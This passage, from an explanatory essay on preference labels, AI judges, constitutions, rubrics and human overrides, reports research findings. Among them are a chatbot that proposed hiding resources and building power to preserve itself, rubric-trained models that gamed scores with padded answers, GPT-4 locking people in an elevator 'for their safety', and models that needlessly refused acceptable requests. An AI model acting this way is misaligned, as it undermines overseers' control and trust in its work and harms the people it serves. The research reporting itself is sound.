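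The single label also doesn't show whether people were unsure or firmly divided. Perhaps all 100 people were unsure about the dose and many would choose differently next week. Or 60 may firmly want the figure while 40 firmly think the chatbot should not give it. The percentage is the same in both cases, so the developer would have to ask the same people again to find out which it was. Treating the pair as a near tie loses little if people were unsure, but if they were firm, a model that always states the dose gives the same 40 people an answer they object to every time.

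Recording only that answer A won also discards the reasons for people's choices, which could help the developer find a better answer. If most of the 40 were worried about users who take other medicines, the developer could write a third answer that states the dose and tells those users to check with a pharmacist first. Perhaps 90 of the 100 would prefer it to both originals.

A reward model trained on every label may still not learn from the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained some standard reward models on majority labels and others on all the individual labels. They then measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen pair of responses that divided people as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed. The standard models did so 44–49% of the time with either kind of label, while guessing would give 50%.

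The alternative model gives each answer an average score and a spread instead of a single number. It is trained to match the shares of annotators who strongly preferred an answer, slightly preferred it or called a tie. This version scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2 at detecting disagreement, and it picked the preferred answer as accurately as a standard model. Another version, which predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, scored 65% on HelpSteer2. Both versions detect some disagreement but would still miss many divided questions.

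AI judges can be just as decisive when people disagree as when they agree. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed and one answer complied with a request while the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Training on such a judge's choices would steadily favor compliance in cases where people disagree about how cautious to be.

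Something similar happens when models give advice. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on 2,262 social dilemmas. Ten people had also judged the two possible actions in each dilemma. Where the people split about evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 91% of its repeated answers, on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another more than 83% of the time, so switching chatbots would rarely give a user a different view.

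Taubenfeld and colleagues don't conclude that a chatbot should vary its advice to match public opinion. Users value consistency, and someone who asks about a painkiller twice should be told the dose both times. But if a model advises millions of people and always takes the same side on a divisive question, it pushes them all toward that side. A developer who knows that people are divided can at least decide whether the model should take a side, explain both views or ask the user for more information.

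### Asking an AI judge to predict the split

Developers can ask an AI judge to predict what share of people would choose each answer, as Amin and colleagues did with toxic comments, instead of using the judge's own preference as the label. If that prediction is accurate, a consistent judge could preserve information about disagreement.

How the developer asks makes a large difference. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 59 questions from a US survey about the economy. In one, a model answered many times as if it were a member of the public, and the researchers counted the answers. In the other, the model estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. They measured error as the share of responses that a prediction puts under the wrong option, so predicting 50–50 for a 60–40 split gives an error of 0.10.

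Models that had been through post-training, which includes RLHF, were poor at imitating individuals. Their errors were 0.37–0.46, compared with 0.27 for assuming that every option was equally popular. When the same models estimated percentages directly, their errors were 0.19–0.29, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.14. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that asking for a distribution came much closer to the human spread than asking for single answers. Running an AI judge 100 times and counting its votes is therefore a worse way for a developer to estimate human disagreement than asking it for percentages.

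Newer models seem to do better. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had errors of about 0.06 on opinion surveys after seeing a few examples. They correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 83% and 81% of the time. The questions differed from those in the US survey, so newer models may not account for all of the improvement. Low errors can also be easier to achieve than they look, since assigning every group the national result gave an error of only 0.056 on another set of questions in that study.

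*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested several leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the results of social science experiments. The models underestimated how much people's responses varied within each experimental condition. Their errors in predicting the distribution of responses ranged from 0.125 to 0.164 on the study's scale, compared with 0.076 for a model built specifically to predict human behavior.

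Preference labels may be harder for models to predict than survey results, because models can learn about public opinion from published polls, but nobody has polled the public on two newly written answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on chatbot comparisons from HelpSteer2, and the best correlation between the predicted and actual amount of disagreement was only 0.23.

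On the most divided comparisons, the best language model's prediction of the share of annotators preferring a given response was off by 0.18 on average. Always guessing a 50–50 split would have been more accurate. That guess could be off by at most 0.17, because the researchers had selected pairs on which at least a third of annotators were in the minority. But a constant guess cannot identify which comparisons are divided, which is what a developer needs to know.

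Models trained to reason on tasks with verifiable answers did worse on the divided cases than comparable models trained with human feedback. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that the first group of models usually reasoned as if all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the second took people's different backgrounds into account. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern across 20 datasets, including DICES. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people agreed and worsened them where people were divided. The models in both studies are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated these tests on preference labels with the latest models.

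A judge can also get the overall amount of disagreement right but be wrong about individual questions. Suppose 95% of people choose answer A on half the questions and 25% do on the other half. A judge that predicts 60% every time matches the average but is wrong by 35 points on every question. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version. GPT-5's ratings of computer code had nearly the same overall distribution as experts' ratings, but they did not track the experts' decisions on particular cases.

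An AI judge's confidence in its verdict does not show how divided people are. Ni and colleagues point out that a model can be completely certain of the majority label, and correct about it, even when 40% of people disagree with that label. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found at most a weak correlation between a judge's uncertainty and annotators' disagreement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that leading models were overconfident about moral dilemmas on which people were much less decided.

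Disagreement between models is more promising as a warning sign. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models on texts that people had classified for research, and found that the models disagreed with people more on texts that divided people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose "unknown" or "hard to say" more often when human annotators disagreed. These results are compatible with Taubenfeld and colleagues' findings, because models can disagree more on difficult questions and still disagree far less than people do. If several models split over an answer, the developer has a reason to consult people, but agreement among models is weak evidence that people would agree.

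Even an accurate prediction fits only some of Coyne's roles. It works best as evidence about a community's views, when the developer wants an estimate and can tolerate some error. If the developer has promised representatives of the public a binding say, it cannot keep that promise by forecasting their vote.

The developer also needs some human labels to test the predictions, and most of the test pairs need many labels each. With 25 people per pair, an estimate of a true 60% share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a single pair is weak evidence of the predictions' accuracy. Two hundred pairs, or 5,000 labels, would be enough to show whether the judge regularly overstates agreement on questions that divide people. At the prices Lambert gives, those labels would cost roughly $5,000 to $50,000.

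## Written principles and rubrics as instructions to an AI judge

A developer that uses an AI judge has to tell it what to prefer. Some developers have written a single broad sentence, and others have written a separate list of narrow criteria for each question. Lawmakers face a similar choice between standards and rules, but an AI judge may apply the same instruction to hundreds of thousands of comparisons used in training.

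### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot at Anthropic without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and used it in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered provocative requests. It then criticized each answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrote the answer. In one example, the model first recommended an app for hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and its rewritten answer advised against it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers.

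In the second stage, an AI judge compared two possible replies to a conversation using one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Under one of these principles, which is a standard in Kaplow's sense, the judge chose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge supplied 182,831 labels about harmlessness, while people still supplied the 135,296 labels about helpfulness. Anthropic trained one reward model on both sets.

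Drawing principles at random makes the labels vary even if the judge applies each principle consistently. If 12 of the 16 principles favor answer A and four favor answer B, a random draw gives a label for A 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues had the qualitative impression that drawing from many principles produced a more robust reward model than using a single one.

The researchers also recorded the probability the judge gave each answer, so if it gave answer A 80%, the label was 0.8 rather than simply "A". When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore limited those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the trained model behaved better. With the limit, a confident verdict counted for no more than a 60–40 split among annotators. But the limit shrinks all confident verdicts alike, so the labels don't show which questions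 divide people.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm, and it rarely dodged a question. Part of that advantage probably came from a change of instructions. Anthropic had collected the older labels by asking which answer was more harmless, and this favored refusals to engage. In the new evaluation, it told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Human labels collected under the new instruction might also have produced a less evasive model.

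Too much training made the model overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative requests.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a judge needs a list of specific principles. They trained two reward models on the same questions and answers, changing only the principles the judge used to label them. The first set of principles covered five worrying traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The second set consisted of nine wordings of one idea, that an AI should do what is best for humanity.

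The researchers then tested both reward models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, most of which had one risky answer and one harmless answer. On some traits, the model with the general principle did nearly as well as the model with specific principles. It did worse on statements in which a chatbot insists on its own identity, rating the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. That is understandable, because it isn't obvious how such a statement hurts humanity. The specific principles removed the need to work this out, because someone at Anthropic had already decided that the trait was undesirable.

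General principles also needed a capable model: they worked with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters, but not with one of 52 billion. The largest model was better at recognizing ordinary harmful answers than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. However, this was tested on 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had all agreed, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model judges questions that divide people.

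Kundu and colleagues then trained chatbots with these reward models. They asked each one what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. The chatbot trained with the 2022 principles typically suggested hiding the thing, finding allies and building power. The one trained with the general principle and human helpfulness labels said it would not deceive or harm anyone to keep it. Crowdworkers rated the second chatbot nearly as harmless as the first in ordinary conversations. A chatbot trained with the general principle but without the human helpfulness labels became evasive after about 250 training steps.

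A general principle leaves its interpretation to the judge, which Kundu and colleagues call "a potentially huge problem". They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and in some complicated way on the judge's training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares these methods with legal reasoning, warns that developers may be unable to see the resulting bias before releasing a model. For the painkiller question, "do what is best for humanity" could support either answer. Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

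### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI wanted to give the AI judge much less discretion. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) criticize guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful" for letting the AI judge decide what counts as harmful. They also criticize vague instructions to people. In one of their experiments, some annotators favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

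Their method starts with a policy that sorts requests into three groups: those the model should refuse briefly, those it should refuse with an empathetic reply, and those it should comply with. Much of the outcome depends on how a request is sorted.

The researchers then broke the policy into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it refuses, or that it criticizes the user. An AI grader reads the answer and gives the probability that each statement is true. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to check and adjust the grader's instructions. The largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

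Next, the researchers defined which combinations of statements made an answer ideal, less good or unacceptable. When the model should refuse a request, a refusal with a short apology was ideal, a refusal that scolded the user was less good, and compliance was unacceptable. A language model then wrote four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 requests, so the researchers knew how the answers ranked without collecting more human labels.

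The last step before training was to turn the statements into a reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N

The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model, each p is a probability related to the statements, and each w is a weight. A program adjusts the weights until better answers score higher than worse ones. For every pair, it applies this penalty:

penalty = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

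The penalty is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher. The following invented weights achieve that for three answers to a request the model should refuse.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses (+1.5) | Scolds the user (−1.5) | Complies (−3) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | Yes | No | No | 2.5 |
| Scolding refusal | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | No | 1.2 |
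| Does what the user asked | 3.0 | No | No | Yes | 0.0 |

Ranking by the helpfulness score alone would have reversed the order of these answers. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so an ordinary laptop can fit them in a few minutes, and a developer can quickly refit them after changing its policy.

OpenAI compared three versions of a large model that all learned from human labels about helpfulness. One also learned from human labels about safety, and another used the rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

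| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The combined score is a kind of average that gives the two kinds of success equal weight, though they may not be equally important. Compared with human safety labels, rule-based rewards cut needless refusals by 12.3 percentage points, but 2.7% of the resulting answers contained disallowed content. If both rates applied to the same number of conversations, the model trained on human labels would be the better choice once an unsafe answer was more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. In real use, harmless requests are far more common than dangerous ones, which favors the rule-based rewards.

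The model trained on human labels might also have done better with better data. After OpenAI's first attempt, it refused every acceptable request in the evaluation because the data contained too few examples of needless refusals with low ratings. The researchers corrected the data, but the problem may still have affected the final model. They also judged answers against OpenAI's own policy, so the experiment shows that the rules conveyed the policy well, but not whether the policy was good.

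### A separate rubric for each question

Developers have since extended detailed instructions well beyond safety. In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, the AI judge receives a different rubric for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of such rubrics in medicine, science, the humanities and the training of software agents. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations.

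A rubric for the painkiller question might give five points for stating the maximum daily dose, three for a warning not to exceed it, and two for advice to check other medicines. The reward is the share of available points:

reward = points for satisfied criteria / all available points

An answer with the dose and the warning scores 8/10, or 0.8, while "Ask a doctor" scores 0. Whoever writes the rubric therefore settles most of the annotators' dispute before the judge reads either answer.

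This makes the reward easier to inspect than a verdict on overall quality. But the model learns to earn points, and the rubric covers only some of what makes an answer good. The rubric in the example deducts no points for ten paragraphs of irrelevant advice. Reinforcement learning makes any behavior that raises the score more common, whereas an under-inclusive rule in a statute can go unexploited for years.

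### How a model learns to satisfy the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways this training can go wrong. The judge may award points an answer has not earned, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judge applies it correctly.

In one study, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical questions, once with a weak AI judge and once with a stronger one. A panel of three leading models then checked the credit the judges awarded. With the weak judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of newly awarded credit near the start of training and 65% later on. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

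A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. The panel compared answers from the model trained with the stronger judge to answers from the untrained version. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

| Quality, on a seven-point scale | Change after training |
|---|---|
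| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalized errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways in which it could be misleading or bloated.

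Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these figures are correlations. They could also do only one training run for each setup, and the judges that worked without rubrics were still AI models. However, Dubois and colleagues found that AI judges often prefer longer answers, and these judges preferred the untrained model even though training had made the answers much longer. A bias toward length would therefore have hidden some of the damage.

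*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern across three training runs. The trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. It scored higher on the kind of criteria used in training but lower on criteria from physicians. Without a rubric, one AI judge preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and another preferred it in nearly all. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared 2,000 characters into the answer. A rubric that checks only for that advice would give full credit, although a frightened parent might stop reading before reaching it.

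Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot keep optimizing for the same list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, and *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training starts. Leaving out criteria at random may make a rubric harder to exploit, but it cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. The other two methods can, if the process that revises the rubric detects the omission.

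### Scoring by rubric or choosing between answers

A developer could avoid listing criteria by asking which of two answers is better overall. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with rubric scoring on 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause to favor a client. Practicing lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 direct comparisons.

Finding a standard of quality that favored neither method was difficult. The researchers used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to each task at three intended levels of quality. They then used a rank correlation to measure how well each method recovered the intended order. The correlation is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighboring answers have swapped places, and −1 for the reverse order.

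Direct comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908, while rubric scores averaged 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long. AI graders showed the same pattern, so busy lawyers filling in rubrics carelessly does not fully explain the gap.

The difference between single judgments was smaller. A single comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. Combining several judgments removes much of the noise, so a modest advantage in each can become a large one in the final ranking.

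The result depends on how the researchers created the three levels. They used prompts rather than work from stronger and weaker lawyers, although a lawyer with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic. The prompts may have changed qualities, such as judgment or persuasiveness, that these rubrics did not measure well. The experiment also tested evaluation, not training. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with checklists followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based reward models. Rubrics may therefore suit tasks whose requirements can be listed, while direct comparisons may suit work whose quality experts can recognize more easily than define.

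Direct comparisons also have a drawback, since they record only the result. If a client asks why one brief ranked above another, a rubric provides a reason for each point.

### One text, several readings

Detailed instructions still need interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot that operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in the elevator for their safety. Later it reinterpreted the same law and let them out, because it decided that keeping them there would do more harm.

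He and colleagues tested 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. Five AI models judged whether real chatbot answers complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the answers. For a rule that an answer should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed on more than 85% of the answers. A developer who switched judges could therefore be training on a different interpretation of the same rule.

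Courts limit this kind of variation partly through canons of interpretation, conventions for reading legal texts. The researchers gave the models 12 such approaches, one at a time. One was to read a rule narrowly, by its words, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. Naming an approach usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, although some approaches worked for one rule and not for another. Without a named approach, the models generally leaned toward the broad reading.

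Rewriting the rules worked even better. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that led a judge to the same verdict under all 12 approaches. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they are evenly split. For a rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. An average of 0.413 is about what you would get if one of the 12 verdicts differed from the rest in every conversation.

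Another revision increased agreement but may have changed what the rule requires. The original rule required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Under a literal reading, a pancake recipe breaks that rule because it does not oppose torture. The revised rule forbids an answer to "promote or condone" them. A recipe plainly complies, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But if a user asks whether torture is ever justified and the model neutrally lists the arguments on both sides, the original rule arguably requires the model to object, while the revised one may not. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

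The easiest way to make judges agree is to ask them an easier question. "Prefer the shorter answer", for example, would produce almost no disagreement, but it would be a terrible rule. He et al. penalize large edits in one of their two methods, which helps, but they acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may still not match what the rule's author intended.

### When principles conflict

A specification's principles can also conflict, so that no answer fully satisfies all of them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user has to address a company's board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. A model cannot easily both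 follow this instruction and give the board an honest picture.

The researchers gave these requests to 12 leading models and looked for cases in which the answers differed sharply. They expected models to disagree more where a specification is vague or contradictory. To test this, they asked three AI judges whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed.

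If five models answer in very different ways and all break the specification, perhaps no available answer complies. The models could also have failed for separate reasons, so each case needs a closer look. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found both direct contradictions between principles and ambiguous wording.

The judges disagreed too. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42, close to the figure for the human experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote of the judges, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. A developer who used only one judge would not see this disagreement.

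### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic has moved further toward relying on judgment since 2022. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January, mostly describes factors and priorities that its model Claude should weigh, and explains the reasons behind them. It keeps a few "hard constraints" that Claude should never break. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a ban on meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. An absolute rule makes sense there because one wrongly granted exception could do far more harm than many wrongly refused ones.

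Anthropic argues that rules may not cover some situations, and that a highly capable model should be able to use its judgment there, just as companies trust experienced senior professionals to use theirs without a rigid checklist. According to the law-review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic also hopes that a model that understands the reasons for its instructions will apply them better in new situations. The experiments by Kundu and colleagues offer some support, since a general principle discouraged many traits that it did not name. But Kundu and colleagues also found that specific principles gave finer control.

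The reasons for trusting senior professionals may not apply to a model. A hospital trusts an experienced doctor partly because colleagues have watched her decide difficult cases for years, and her errors affect only her own patients. A model may have no comparable record on an unfamiliar question, and it can make the same error in every conversation where the question comes up. Anyone can check whether Claude stated a dose, but outsiders would find it hard to say whether it had broken an instruction to weigh several considerations wisely.

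Much of Claude's constitution consists of broad principles, but it also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples, Yuval Shany notes in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. This gives readers something to check judgments against.

OpenAI's Model Spec also mixes general principles with specific rules, but relies more on an explicit order of authority. In its 2025 editions, OpenAI's highest-level rules took priority over instructions from developers who build products with its models, and developers' instructions took priority over users'. A company that runs a pharmacists' website could therefore tell the model to state doses directly, within OpenAI's limits.

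According to Mu and colleagues, OpenAI wanted detailed safety policies so that the company, rather than the AI judge, would decide which requests a chatbot should refuse and in what style. A general guideline leaves those decisions to the judge. Detailed policies also let the company change one behavior without rewriting everything else, and let users and developers predict what the model will do.

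The main objection comes from the stress test. The more text a document has, the more its instructions can conflict, and an order of authority does not by itself show how to weigh two principles of the same rank. OpenAI revises the document and may have removed some of the contradictions that Zhang and colleagues found. But AI judges can also read each clause it adds to resolve a conflict in different ways.

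## Fixed defaults with human exceptions

An AI judge will apply some of its instructions to cases where the result is plainly wrong, however the developer writes them. The developer can allow for this by treating the judge's verdict as a default that stands unless a person gives a reason to depart from it. US judges have used the sentencing guidelines in roughly this way since *Booker* made them advisory.

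### The professor with a broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared formulas with experts, gave the standard example of a justified exception. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% probability that he will go to the movies tonight. His doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but any sensible person would see at once that the prediction should be dropped. In the painkiller example, the equivalent might be a user mentioning that they are taking another medicine with the same ingredient.

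Meehl still thought experts should very seldom overrule a formula, and Schauer's warning about officials who mistake ordinary cases for exceptional ones can be written as a general condition. Suppose the default is wrong in a share b of comparisons. Reviewers correct a share h of those errors, but also wrongly reverse a share f of the labels that were right. Allowing exceptions reduces the number of errors only if:

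b × h > (1 − b) × f

If the default is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, they fix 3% of all labels. If they also see exceptions where there are none and reverse 2% of the correct labels, the overall error rate falls from 5% to 3.9%. If they reverse 4% of the correct labels, it rises to 5.8%, so they add more errors than they remove even though they catch most of the default's mistakes.

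If every error does equal harm, more than half of all departures from the default have to be right. The required share is lower when missing a real exception does more harm than inventing one. If it does ten times as much harm, only about one departure in eleven has to be right.

### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions allow a fairly direct test of this condition. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, but judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and rejected 54% of its detention recommendations. By law, the judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new offense,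 so the researchers could measure how well the judges did.

A judge who prefers to release more people will see more misconduct, even if the judge is no worse at recognizing risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe whether they would have missed court. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate these defendants' behavior from that of similar people whom other judges released.

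On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Those six would have been hard to pick out in advance. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they placed more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges placed more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while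 on release.

The researchers also built an algorithm that imitated the judges' own release decisions, much as Goldberg's formulas had imitated psychologists. It outperformed the weaker judges but not the better ones. This suggests that the better judges had recognized cases that warranted an exception, while most of their colleagues were adding noise.

Public pressure does not seem to improve overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behavior.

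### Mistakes and different aims

Hiring managers seem to make similar mistakes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to the NBER summary *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group but could still hire whomever they liked. Workers stayed about 15% longer once firms used the test. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations made worse hires on average. This result compares managers, not individual decisions, so some exceptions may still have been good.

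People can also depart from a default because they have a different aim. In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a risk score that recommended alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk, nonviolent offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that offenders who just qualified for the recommendation received sentences about 23% shorter than those who just missed it. But judges followed the recommendation in less than half of cases, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

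One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores because age strongly predicts crime. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was four points. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy, though this leniency looks like prediction error if the only aim is to prevent crime. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

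Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more often lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward black defendants with the same scores.

An annotator who rejects the AI judge's preference for stating a dose may have misjudged the danger, or may value caution more than the developer does. Correcting a misjudgment improves the labels under any policy. Whether the annotator's greater caution should count depends on whether annotators have authority over the policy, in Coyne's sense. No later event will show the developer which explanation is correct, so the developer has to ask the annotator for a reason.

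### Do people notice a wrong suggestion?

A default affects the people who are supposed to check it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release turns out badly.

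Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check labels they believe an AI has suggested. The researchers planted errors among ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions and asked 2,784 participants to check the figures against tables from company reports. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the task's written rules to recognize.

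If an AI judge is wrong on 10% of labels and reviewers catch 31% of its errors, 6.9% of the labels stay wrong even if the reviewers introduce no new errors. The experiment does not show how much trust in the AI contributed to the missed errors, because every participant saw its suggestion and applying the rules was the hardest part of the task. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

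Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. A presumptive default has a similar effect if people must give a reason to depart from it but not to accept it. The extra work discourages careless exceptions and some good ones. A developer could reduce the imbalance by asking for a reason either way, or by having annotators choose an answer before they see the AI judge's label.

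### Choosing which comparisons people label

Having people review every AI label would give up most of the savings from using AI labels. A router instead sends some comparisons to people and the rest to the AI judge. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), researchers trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and AI labels. They then picked the mixture with the best predicted result.

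In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use a reward model as the router. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels, then use it to score both answers in each pair. If the answer GPT-4o chose scores far higher than the other, the label fits a strong pattern in the data and is probably right. If the scores are close, or the rejected answer scores higher, the label is more doubtful.

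People label a batch of the doubtful pairs. The researchers add several copies of each human label to the AI labels that seem most reliable, train a new reward model, and repeat the process. After about five rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's preference data, this raised agreement with the human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%, using human labels for only 6% of the pairs. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs produced about a sixteenth of that gain. The team then trained chatbots and text summarizers on the different sets of labels, and an AI judge compared each model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

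| Labels used in training | Conversations won | Summaries won |
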